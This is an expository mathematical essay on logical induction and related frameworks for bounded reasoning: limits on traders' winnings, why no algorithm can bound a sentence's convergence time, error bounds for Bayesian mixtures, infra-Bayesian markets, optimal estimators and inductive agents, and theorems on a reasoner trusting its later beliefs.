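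A single opinionated trader can also do harm. Suppose that trader 1 buys "this digit of π is even" below 90 cents and sells it above 90 cents, and no other active trader trades on that digit. Trader 1's order is zero at 90 cents, so the market maker can post that price. The trader spends nothing to keep the price there, because it buys nothing at 90 cents. It risks its budget only once another trader starts selling, and it loses the money only when the digit is settled. Until then, an agent that consults the price will find 0.9 when it should find 0.5.

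New traders also take a few days to have any effect. Suppose trader k orders one share of a sentence at any price below 90 cents, and again no other trader places an order. All its copies together have weight 2^−k, so on day k the firm orders 2^−k shares. Even if these shares cost nothing, they can gain at most 2^−k dollars. The market maker allows a gain of that size on day k, so it can leave the price at 0. Ten days later the allowance is about a thousand times smaller, so a new order of the same size would push the price up to about 90 cents or more.

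It would be natural to order the list by program length, since simple patterns are usually the ones worth learning first. There are about 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so a trader of that length would have a number near 10^30 and would enter on about day 10^30. Its limit on winnings would have more than 10^29 digits.

Most of this waste comes from halving the weight at every place in the list. The derivation also works with other weights, as long as the weighted losses have a finite sum. We could give each trader whose program has L bits a weight of 2^−2L and admit it on day L. There are 2^L programs of length L, so the weights add up to at most 1, and the limit on winnings becomes 3 × 2^(2L+b) − b. For 100 bits and a budget of 1 dollar, this is about 10^61 dollars. A trader that reinvests everything would reach that limit in about 1,300 rounds, a tolerable number of mistakes if the proofs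 come quickly.

### Why no algorithm can name the date

For a logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no computable formula gives an upper bound, however loose, on how long each sentence's price takes to become nearly right.

Suppose there were one, which gave for every sentence φ a day after which the price stays within 1/4 of its limit. Compute the price just after that day. If φ is provable, its limiting price is 1, so the price must be at least 3/4. If φ is refutable, the price must be at most 1/4. We could therefore answer "yes" if the price is above one half and "no" otherwise, and we would have an algorithm that always stops, answers "yes" to every provable sentence and answers "no" to every refutable one. (It may answer either way if a sentence is neither.)

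No such algorithm can exist if the theory is consistent. Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence σ that is equivalent to "the algorithm answers no to σ". If the algorithm answers "no", Peano arithmetic can prove this by going through the computation, so σ is provable and the answer should have been "yes". If the algorithm answers "yes", Peano arithmetic can refute σ in the same way, so the answer should have been "no".

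Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the formula only has to work for provable sentences. For each provable φ and each margin ε, it gives a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. With such a formula, we could decide whether any φ is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the formula gives, on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so for a small enough ε the price eventually stays below 1 − ε and the second search succeeds. No algorithm can decide which sentences are provable, so the formula can't exist.

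The result holds for every logical inductor, however much computing time it uses. Every theorem still has such a day, but no general method can find that day or even an upper bound on it.

This is consistent with the limit on winnings, which is easy to compute once you know the trader's number and budget. That limit is in dollars, and converting it into a number of days requires knowing how long the proofs take. No computable function of a sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, since otherwise we could decide provability by checking all proofs up to that length.

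### The cost of a single day

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their algorithm. They say the running time isn't fully specified, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They expect some trade-off between the time it takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but leave this as an open problem.

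The search for prices shows why "Logical Induction" calls the runtime "abysmal". If the day's order involves only ten sentences, and prices are in whole cents, there are 101^10 possible price lists, or about 10^20. For each list, the market maker has to check the order's gain under all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten sentences true or false. With 300 sentences, there are about 10^90 labellings for every price list. Whole cents may also become too coarse as the allowed gain shrinks. The budgeter also has to check plausible worlds for past days, and the firm has to run every trader admitted so far, including some whose time limits are polynomials of very high degree.

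The number of days is also a poor measure of effort. The forum post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows this by reading an ordinary logical inductor only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth reading is on day 2^(2^n). If we renumber these days as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the result is a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit, because a trader allowed polynomial time on day 2^(2^n) has more than enough time to run any exponential-time trader's program for day n. The same prices meet a stronger standard only because the days were renumbered. The post also notes that the reverse doesn't hold, since the prices on the days in between could never converge and the sparse sequence would still pass the test.

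A later construction replaces the brute-force search with a hypothetical device. The post *bounded oracle induction* assumes an oracle that can say whether a randomised program outputs 1 with probability above a given level, provided that the program stays within a time limit. The algorithm picks a trader's program by tossing coins, which favours short programs, and picks a budget with a probability that halves for each extra dollar. If traders get f(t) steps on day t and the market considers l(t) yes-or-no questions, the oracle has to handle running times of order

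l(t)³ + t³ l(t)² + l(t) f(t) + f(t) log f(t).

With 2t questions and t² steps, for example, this grows like t⁵. But the algorithm relies on the oracle to tell it immediately whether any labelling satisfies a given logical formula, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. It is also unknown whether the construction keeps all the properties of logical induction. The post shows that it would if two of the traders in the original proofs could work without ever risking a loss of more than a dollar in one day.

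Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which, like many practical methods, combines experts and rewards the accurate ones. For a practical version, they suggest using a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps.

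A small collection of traders would have a much lower limit on winnings. If 100 traders have equal weight and a budget of 1 dollar each, and all are active from the first day, the same derivation shows that none can win more than 199 dollars. At 10 cents per mistake, each can profit from at most 1,990 mistakes. This assumes that the approximate prices still keep the combined order's total gain below a dollar, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

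*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) similarly proposes training a language model against an adversary that searches its probabilities for profitable bets, using increasingly capable classes of traders. As in logical induction, the bets are settled by looking at the worlds that remain possible, so the training doesn't need a fixed list of facts. But a model that withstands a restricted class of traders is protected only from the patterns those traders can detect, whereas the theorems about logical inductors rely on a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.

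## Frameworks that give explicit bounds on error

No general method can determine a date by which a logical inductor's prices become reliable. But in simpler kinds of prediction, a reasoner's total error can have a limit that holds from the first step. The standard example is a Bayesian mixture, which predicts a sequence of observations by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses.

### A limit on the total loss

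Suppose each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next observation, based on the observations so far. The mixture starts with a weight for each hypothesis, and the weights add up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, the mixture multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

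We can measure errors by *log loss*. A forecaster that gave probability p to what happened loses ln(1/p), in units called nats. It loses nothing if it gave 100%, 0.69 nats if it gave 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%. The probabilities from each step multiply to give P, the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence x_1, …, x_n, so the total loss after n steps is ln(1/P).

The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is the weighted sum of the hypotheses' probabilities for it. None of the terms in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For a hypothesis h with starting weight w,

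M(x_1 … x_n) ≥ w × h(x_1 … x_n), and therefore ln(1/M) ≤ ln(1/h) + ln(1/w).

At every step of every possible sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds h's by at most ln(1/w), which is about 6.9 nats if w is 1/1024.

If h is always certain and always right, the mixture can lose at most 6.9 nats in total. It loses at least 0.69 nats each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less, so it can do this at most ten times. It can give the actual outcome 90% or less at most 65 times. We can't tell when the last of these mistakes will happen, but at least 990 of the first 1,000 forecasts will favour the right answer.

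The bound also applies to the first forecast alone, but if h gave the first observation probability 1, it guarantees only that the mixture gave it at least 1/1024.

This guarantee requires every hypothesis to give a probability to every observation, including the ones it has no useful information about. The reasoner also has to run all the hypotheses, which takes longer than running any one of them. Each answer has to arrive before the next forecast, because the mixture uses it to update the weights. The logical induction algorithm has a comparable limit on mistakes, but a mistake counts toward that limit only when a proof settles the question.

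### A pattern in half of the bits

A mixture can satisfy its error bound and still miss a simple pattern. Suppose every bit in a sequence is 0, and the mixture contains two hypotheses, each with weight one half. Under hypothesis A, the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses. Hypothesis B is the same with odd and even swapped.

Bit 1 is 0, which B had predicted with certainty and A had given 50%. The weights are now 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so the mixture gives probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 to bit 2 being 0. When bit 2 is also 0, the weights return to 1/2 each and the cycle repeats. The mixture will always give each even bit a 2/3 chance of being 0, although A predicted them correctly from the start.

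After 2,000 bits, A has lost 1,000 × 0.69 nats on the odd bits and B has lost the same amount on the even bits. The mixture has lost exactly as much as each of them, so its regret (its total loss minus that of the best hypothesis) is zero. The bound compares the mixture only with each hypothesis's performance over the whole sequence, and neither A nor B performs well over all of it.

Adding the hypothesis "every bit is 0" would fix this example. But if the odd bits came from a calculation too slow for any ordinary hypothesis, there might be no hypothesis to add that fits the whole sequence. One hypothesis might have the odd bits built in but be wrong about the even ones, and it could repeatedly regain its weight.

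If "bit 2n is 0" is provable for every n, a logical inductor learns the even bits by provability induction, regardless of the odd bits. A trader makes money only when its predictions are better than the current prices. Once the odd bits are priced correctly, a trader that predicts them well stops profiting from them, so it can't keep covering losses from bad bets on the even bits. In the mixture, by contrast, B gains weight relative to A at every odd bit, no matter how well the mixture already predicts those bits.

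### When the answers come late

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied forecasting when answers don't arrive promptly. They wanted to predict large computations after observing many small ones, so they had to let the delay between forecast and answer grow without limit. They mostly studied random outcomes instead of real computations so that each forecast would have a correct probability.

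Their main example has the same growing clusters as the calibration example, with coin tosses in place of digits of π: one prediction about the first toss, ten about the second, a hundred about the third, and so on. The forecasters learn how a coin landed only after they have made all their predictions about it. The best forecast is again 50%, which loses a quarter of a point each time if error is the square of the gap between forecast and truth. After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and the 50% forecaster has lost about 278 points. If the fourth coin landed heads, a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has lost at most 111 points, and the same is true of a gambler who always predicts tails if it landed tails.

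So after every coin, one of the two gamblers leads the best forecaster by at least 15% of the number of predictions. A forecaster could avoid this only by favoring the correct side of every coin, which nobody can do with fair coins. In this setting the average regret per prediction can't go to zero, so the total can't stay below a constant like 6.9.

Some methods from learning theory work even with unbounded delays. In *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020), a single agent knows how late each answer was and adjusts its learning rate to match. But the learning rate has to account for answers that haven't arrived yet, which make up about nine tenths of all the answers by the end of each run of predictions in the coin example.

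Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm, EvOp, that compares two forecasters on a sparse series of predictions instead of by total loss. Each prediction in the series was made after the answer to the previous one had arrived. In the coin example, this allows about one prediction per coin, so a lucky guess no longer counts a thousand times. EvOp then follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison, with a handicap for forecasters further down the list. Forecasters may abstain, so one could predict only the even bits.

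If some forecaster on the list gives the correct probabilities on a subsequence, and the answers there all arrive eventually, EvOp's forecasts on that subsequence converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The time this takes is also bounded if the list is finite and its forecasters never abstain and keep disagreeing. Let g(n) be the step by which the answer to prediction n has arrived. If the forecasters disagree at every step, the waiting time is proportional to g(g(g(…))), where the number of times g is applied grows with the logarithm of 1/p, and p is the accepted chance of failure.

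Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". Suppose, for illustration, that each halving of p takes one more repetition, so that ten are enough for 99.9% confidence. If the answer to prediction n arrives by step 2n, ten repetitions starting from n = 1 lead to step 1,024. If it arrives by step 10^n, they lead to a power tower of ten 10s. If some of the computations never finish, there is no bound.

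EvOp is also not guaranteed to match the best forecaster on the list if that forecaster is good but not optimal. For actual computations, whose results aren't random, the proof would need a definition of sequences that look random to a limited set of experts, which the paper leaves open. The theorems about logical inductors apply to such computations but give no time bound.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

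If the answers are prompt, we can solve the problem with the even bits by letting a hypothesis sit out some steps and treating its forecast on those steps as equal to the mixture's. The mixture's forecast is then the weighted average over the hypotheses taking part. On the steps a hypothesis sits out, its loss equals the mixture's, so these losses cancel in the earlier inequality. On the remaining steps, the mixture loses at most ln(1/w) more in total than the hypothesis. For example, if a hypothesis with weight 1/1024 covers only the even bits and is always certain and right about them, the mixture gives the truth 50% or less on at most ten even bits.

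Learning theorists call such hypotheses *sleeping experts*. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) points out that they cover patterns of this kind if you only want to predict the next observation. But partial knowledge can take other forms. Suppose each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all we know is that the next one will be odd. This rules out 0 and 2 but leaves open how likely 1 is compared with 3, so it doesn't determine a forecast for any step.

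An *incomplete model* is a set of probability distributions over sequences of observations that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For example, "the next number is odd" corresponds to the set of all distributions in which the next number is certainly odd. If a noisy sensor shows one of three values at random 30% of the time, each value has a probability of at least 0.1, so the sensor satisfies the model containing all distributions that give each value at least that probability.

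Kosoy's forecaster works like a logical inductor. Each model has a set of gamblers that are sure to profit if the model is true and the forecast strays from it, and the forecaster chooses its forecasts so that all the gamblers together make no profit. If the set of models is countable, the forecast converges with probability 1 to every true model in the set. This holds even if several models are true at once and an adversary who reacts to the forecasts controls everything those models leave open.

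The theorem covers forecasts beyond the next step. If every second bit copies the one before it, the forecaster's probability that the two bits will match 50 pairs ahead goes to 1. But the theorem guarantees this only in the limit, with no stated rate, and Kosoy leaves computing time out of the analysis.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove finite-time regret bounds for an agent that also makes choices. On each round, the agent takes an action, sees an observation, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Their approach belongs to *infra-Bayesianism*, in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Here, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions over observations for each action, and the environment can pick any distribution in that set on each round. The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in its set.

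Their forecaster is again a prediction market, but with a finite list of models and one bettor for each. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true and the market's forecast is far from it, that model's bettor can expect to gain, and it can't end up with more than all the money. For a list of N models, any true model on it, and any accepted chance of failure δ, the total error is at most

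ln(2N/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The error on each round is the squared Hellinger distance between the forecast and the nearest distribution that the model allows, averaged over the actions the agent might take. Hellinger distance measures how different two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With 1,024 models and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is 12.2. About 7.6 of this is ln 2048, from the bettor's starting share of 1/2048, and the other 4.6 is ln 100, from the 1% chance of failure. The squared error can therefore exceed 0.1 on at most 122 rounds, however long the agent runs. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for ordinary Bayesian updating, so allowing partial hypotheses reduces accuracy very little.

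A forecast that is accurate in this sense can still be too high. Suppose a true model implies that some action yields an average reward of at least 0.7. If the action yields 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the model, but the agent always gets less than predicted. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the forecast reward is too high. With 99% probability, this keeps the total overestimate after T rounds below about 4.7 × √T, which is 470 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.047 per round. The bound rules nothing out over the first 22 rounds, because it is larger than the number of rounds and the overestimate can't exceed 1 per round.

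The agent's regret is the gap between its total reward and the total that the best action would be guaranteed to earn on average under a true model. If the best guaranteed average is 0.7, the agent is compared with 0.7 per round, even if the environment turns out to give more. Appel and Kosoy bound this regret by the sum of the total overestimate, an allowance for the chance of failure, and a term for the reward the agent gives up while it can't yet tell the models apart. In one setting, where each round is an episode with a fixed number of situations and actions, their bound grows roughly like √T, where T is the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000.

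The same market design gives a logarithmic bound here, so the design can't be what makes it so hard to say when a logical inductor's errors will occur. The problem here differs in having a finite list of models, an answer after every round, and no limit on computing time. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithms aren't computationally efficient.

### The best estimate for a given amount of time

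A different way to set a standard for limited reasoners is to compare them with one another. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a car whose number plate is 7614829. A friend bets you that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1 in your favour. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that it is odd and divisible by neither 3 nor 5. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, and ruling out these three divisors raises the chance to over 20%. You need only about 9% to break even, so you should take the bet. (You would lose, as the number is 271 × 28,099.)

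The 20% isn't a property of the number itself. It comes from treating the number as one of many similar ones and using the tests that you have time for. Kosoy therefore starts with a probability distribution over questions for each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P that runs in time polynomial in k is *optimal* if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

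E[(P(k,x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k,x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) goes to zero at a specified kind of rate.

This standard doesn't depend on a history of bets, so an estimator can be optimal before proofs are available. If the questions concern a bit that no polynomial-time program can guess noticeably better than chance, as in standard constructions from cryptography, the estimator that always answers one half is optimal. Any two optimal estimators for the same questions differ by an amount that goes to zero on average, whereas two logical inductors can disagree completely about the same questions on the same day.

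In one version of the definition, an optimal estimator's average squared error exceeds a rival's by at most M/(K + 1), where K measures the available computing time. If M is 10 and K is 999, the excess is at most 0.01. But M can be different for each rival, and the definition doesn't limit its size, so the formula alone doesn't show how large the excess can be. An estimator with a small average error can also still give absurd answers to rare questions.

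Kosoy proves that such an estimator exists for any set of questions if it may use a short hint for each size. The hint is essentially the name of the best short program for that size, and finding it may be very slow or impossible. A more practical construction works when a program can produce questions together with roughly unbiased estimates of their answers. For instance, you could multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. You know the answer because you chose the primes, but someone who sees only the product doesn't. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits, it would try about two million programs on 160,000 examples.

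Kosoy limits the theory to families of questions partly because a bet on whether a number is prime can be settled in a known amount of time, while a bet on whether an odd perfect number exists might never be settled. Logical induction assigns a probability to a single sentence like the second, but Kosoy doubts that such a probability is meaningful.

### Judging promises by results

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent by the rewards it expects and the rewards it gets. The agent faces a sequence of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and gives an estimated reward for it, called a promise. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the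 long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promise exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so even one with no money can eventually bid.

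Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems are guarantees in the limit. For example, if one option is always known to give a reward of at least 0.6, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least 0.6. If remote digits of π look random to the agent, it learns to bet on them at even odds, but the theorems don't require it to do so at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet on an open conjecture in practice.

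The proof nevertheless contains a finite-time bound. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimate after any round is at most the total allowance given out by then. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) on round n. The total after 1,000 rounds is about 12.3, so the agent has overestimated by at most about 0.012 per round on average. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the bound of 1.64 after one round rules nothing out.

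This bound limits disappointment, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses well. Suppose hypothesis 1 bids 0.5 and always delivers it, hypothesis 10 would always deliver 0.6, and no other hypothesis bids as much as 0.5. Hypothesis 1 can afford its bid from the second round on. Hypothesis 10 receives only 1/(100n) on round n, so it can't bid 0.5 until 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n reaches 50, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. Until then, the agent's estimates are almost perfect, but it earns 0.5 per round when it could earn 0.6.

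The designer can shorten the wait by choosing a larger allowance, but this loosens the limit on overestimates. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the conditions of the proof, hypothesis 10 can outbid hypothesis 1 after about 660 rounds. By then the total allowance is about 82, so the bound on the average overestimate has risen to 0.12 per round.

Bounding regret instead is impossible for some decisions if the agent is deterministic. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this very decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes A could have had 1 from B, and an agent that takes B gets nothing and could have had 0.5, so a deterministic agent's regret is at least 0.5 every time. Choosing at random, in a way the environment can't predict, would allow the average regret to go to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality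 should require randomizing.

They also show that low regret can be the wrong goal. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 and has regret 0.25, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B gets 0.25 and has no regret. A small regret bound may therefore lead an agent to a worse result if the payoffs depend on what kind of agent is choosing, as they do when other players can predict the agent.

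### The guarantees compared

| Framework | What is predicted | Type of guarantee | What it assumes | What follows for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | the next observation | total log loss within ln(1/w) of each hypothesis, at every step | complete hypotheses, time to run them all, prompt answers | the observation gets at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gave it |
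| EvOp | outcomes with growing delays | convergence to the correct probabilities, with a very weak time bound in special cases | random outcomes, and a forecaster on the list that is optimal where it predicts | nothing |
| Incomplete models | all future observations | convergence to every true model, with no rate | a true model on the list, unlimited computing time | nothing |
| Infra-Bayesian market of Appel and Kosoy | the observation that follows each action | total squared error at most ln(2N/δ), with probability 1 − δ | a true model on a finite list, prompt answers, unlimited computing time | nothing, since the bound is above the largest possible error for one round |
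| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | answers to questions drawn from a known distribution | average squared error as low as any polynomial-time rival's, up to a vanishing term | hints, or a way to generate answered examples, for the existence proofs | there are no steps, and nothing follows for small questions |
| Boundedly rational inductive agents | the reward of the chosen option | good average reward in the limit; for the auction, total overestimate at most the allowance paid so far | a reward after each choice | nothing, if the first allowance is above 1 |
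| Logical inductors | the truth of sentences | no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices | a deductive process that lists proven sentences | nothing, since the prices can be arbitrary |

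## What a reasoner expects its later beliefs to be

A reasoner that can't tell how accurate its beliefs are can still predict how they will change. Suppose it gives a sentence 50% today but expects to give it 70%, on average, by day 200. If it expects to find reasons for a higher probability, it should raise the probability now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor eventually stops making this mistake.

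### Expected values on a given day

Their theorems need a reasoner that can estimate numbers as well as judge sentences. A formula X is a *logically uncertain variable* if the axioms prove that exactly one number satisfies it. An example is "one tenth of the 10^100th digit of π". For variables between 0 and 1, the reasoner's expected value on day n is an average of n prices:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

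On day 10, a reasoner that considers all ten digits equally likely gives these claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0. These probabilities average 0.45, one tenth of the average digit, 4.5.

An average of prices can't exceed 1. The more obvious formula, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds up the results, could give a total above 1 because an immature market might give high prices to several incompatible values at once.

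The reasoner's own future prices are also logically uncertain variables, because a program computes them. "P_200(φ)" describes a definite number, but on day 100 the reasoner doesn't have time to compute it. In the theorems, quotation marks show that the reasoner has only the description.

A *deferral function* f maps every day n to a later day f(n) > n. Some program must compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Both 2n and 10^n qualify.

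### The four theorems

In each theorem, φ_1, φ_2, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, X_1, X_2, … is an efficiently computable sequence of variables between 0 and 1, and f is any deferral function. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides goes to 0 as n grows, and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side is less than the right goes to 0. The axioms must be strong enough to reason about computable functions.

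*Expected future expectations* is the basic result:

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)").

The reasoner's estimate of a quantity today matches its estimate today of what it will estimate on day f(n).

*No expected net update* applies this to probabilities:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)").

A reasoner with a price of 0.5 today may think its later price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, since these average 0.5. If it thought 0.9 was three times as likely as 0.1, the average would be 0.7, which the theorem rules out for large n.

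But the averages can match even if the reasoner doesn't trust its later self. Suppose it expects a later price of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, but thinks φ has only a 70% chance of being true if the price is 0.9, and a 30% chance if it is 0.1. Its current probability for φ is then 0.5, the same as the average later price, so it expects no net update even though it expects its later self to be overconfident in both directions.

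*No expected net update under conditionals* excludes this:

E_n("X_n × w_f(n)") ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n) × w_f(n)").

Here w_f(n) is a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient rule computes from the prices up to day f(n) and that varies continuously with those prices. In the example, let X be 1 if φ is true and 0 if not, and let the weight be 1 when the later price is near 0.9 and 0 when it is near 0.1. The left side is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the theorem fails for this reasoner.

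*Self-trust* concerns a threshold p_n, which may itself depend on the prices. Let H_n be 0 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at or below p_n, and 1 if it is above p_n by more than a small margin δ_n. In between, H_n rises in a straight line. With 1(φ_n) for the variable that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem is

E_n("1(φ_n) × H_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("H_n").

Dividing both sides by the expected value of H_n shows, roughly, that if the reasoner supposes it will later give φ a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it gives φ at least 95%, even if it thinks φ is unlikely today.

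The division is safe only if the supposition is reasonably probable. If H_n has an expected value of 0.01 and the theorem's approximation is still off by 0.005, the quotient can be off by 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar warning about ordinary conditional probabilities on early days. On day 17, a market might price ψ at 0.01 but "φ and ψ" at 0.12, and the probability of φ given ψ would then be 1,200%. Their definition caps it at 100%.

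### Why the threshold has to be gradual

Some sentences are about the price the reasoner will later give them. Let φ_n be "my price for φ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ_n is false, so a reasoner that supposes this should give φ_n a probability of 0.

Self-trust would therefore be wrong with a sharp threshold at 0.5. A logical inductor learns to keep its price for such a sentence so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on. On day n, it assigns about a 50% probability to the later price being at least 0.5. The left side of the inequality would be 0 and the right side about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

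With a gradual threshold, H_n stays near 0 when the later price is only slightly above 0.5. Both sides are then close to 0, so the theorem holds. The reasoner can therefore trust its later beliefs in general while still knowing better than its later self about a paradox.

### Trading on an expected rise

A trader can profit from an expected rise in price with two orders. Suppose φ costs 50 cents on day n, and a claim that pays the price of φ on day f(n) costs 70 cents. The trader buys φ and sells the claim, which leaves it 20 cents in cash. On day f(n) it sells φ and uses the money to pay what it owes on the claim.

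| Price of φ on day f(n) | Cash from day n | From selling φ | Owed on the claim | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| $0.70 | $0.20 | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.20 |
| $0.95 | $0.20 | $0.95 | $0.95 | $0.20 |

The market has no share that pays a future price, so the trader approximates one with shares in sentences about that price. On day 10 it sells a tenth of a share in each of "the later price of φ is above 0", "the later price of φ is above 0.1" and so on up to 0.9. If the later price is 0.63, seven of these sentences are true and the trader owes 70 cents, which is 7 cents more than φ is then worth. On day n the rounding costs the trader at most 1/n dollars, which soon becomes negligible.

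The trade also requires the market to post a price for φ on both days, but a reasoner that computes beliefs only when asked doesn't do this.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem from preemptive learning. The trader's two positions, one share of φ bought and one claim sold, form a package that costs 50 − 70 = −20 cents on day n. By day f(n), φ and the claim on its current price should cost about the same, because a logical inductor eventually learns to estimate its own current prices correctly. The package then costs about 0.

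This happens for every n, whichever way φ turns out, so once n is large enough, the market must also price the package near 0 on day n.

Exploitation requires winnings that grow without limit, which happens only if the mistake keeps recurring, so a single profit of 20 cents doesn't count. If a logical inductor's prices on day 100 were changed so that φ cost 50 cents and the claim on φ's day-200 price cost 70 cents, it would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore allow a predictable drift on any particular early day.

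The earlier limit on winnings also applies to this trade for the known algorithm. The trade risks at most 80 cents at a time, so a budget of 1 dollar is enough, and trader number 10 can win 20 cents per round for about 30,700 rounds before reaching its limit of 6,143 dollars. A round can last until the deductive process has worked out the price on day f(n).

### How much of an update the reasoner can foresee

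No expected net update fixes the average of the later price but leaves a good deal of freedom about how far the price will move. Write p for today's price and q for the price on day f(n). If the reasoner's expectations follow the usual rules for averages, which a logical inductor's do in the limit, then

p(1 − p) = average of (q − p)² + average of q(1 − q).

When p is 0.5 and q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the equation becomes 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09. The first term on the right is the expected squared movement, and the second measures the uncertainty expected to remain. The expected squared movement therefore cannot exceed p(1 − p). At a price of 0.99 this limit is 0.0099, so the typical movement is at most about 10 cents. A reasoner at 0.1 can give at most a 1 in 9 chance to a later price of 0.9 or more, since otherwise its expected later price would be above 0.1.

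Within these limits, the reasoner may be able to foresee the size of an update without knowing its direction. Suppose the nth claim in a sequence is that a particular remote digit of π is even, and the market will have time to work out that digit by day f(n). Then for all large n, the price on day f(n) will be within a cent of $0 or $1. A logical inductor learns this by provability induction. On day n it prices the claim at about 50 cents and expects the price to move by almost 50 cents, up or down. If day f(n) comes long before anyone could work out the digit, it can instead expect the price to stay near 50 cents. It expects no net update in either case, but the difference matters to an agent that could wait before acting.

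The theorem also doesn't determine when the price will change. It applies to each deferral function separately, so for large n, a reasoner whose price is 0.5 on day n expects an average price of about 0.5 on day 2n, on day n² and on day 2^n. These expectations are consistent with the price changing overnight or staying at 0.5 until day 2^n.

Other theorems cover some questions about timing. Suppose that every program in an efficiently computable sequence runs forever. For any computable function f, the probability that a logical inductor gives on day n to the nth program halting within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. This holds even if the axioms are too weak to prove that the programs run forever, though in that case the inductor can't become certain that they do.

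A reasoner can have an expected value for a later price without knowing which argument will move the price or why. In ordinary probability theory, you can often list the possible discoveries. A detective might think there is a 20% chance of finding a letter that would make her 95% sure Miss Scarlet is guilty, and that she will otherwise be 40% sure. She should then already be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 51% sure. But a reasoner that is short of time usually can't list the proofs it might find.

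A reasoner can also expect no drift in an early belief that is badly wrong. Suppose that on day 100 it assigns 90% probability to each of many claims that a particular remote digit of π is even, and expects to assign exactly 90% on day 200. Its beliefs about these claims satisfy all four theorems with no error. But about half of the claims are false, and it may assign each one 50% on day 200.

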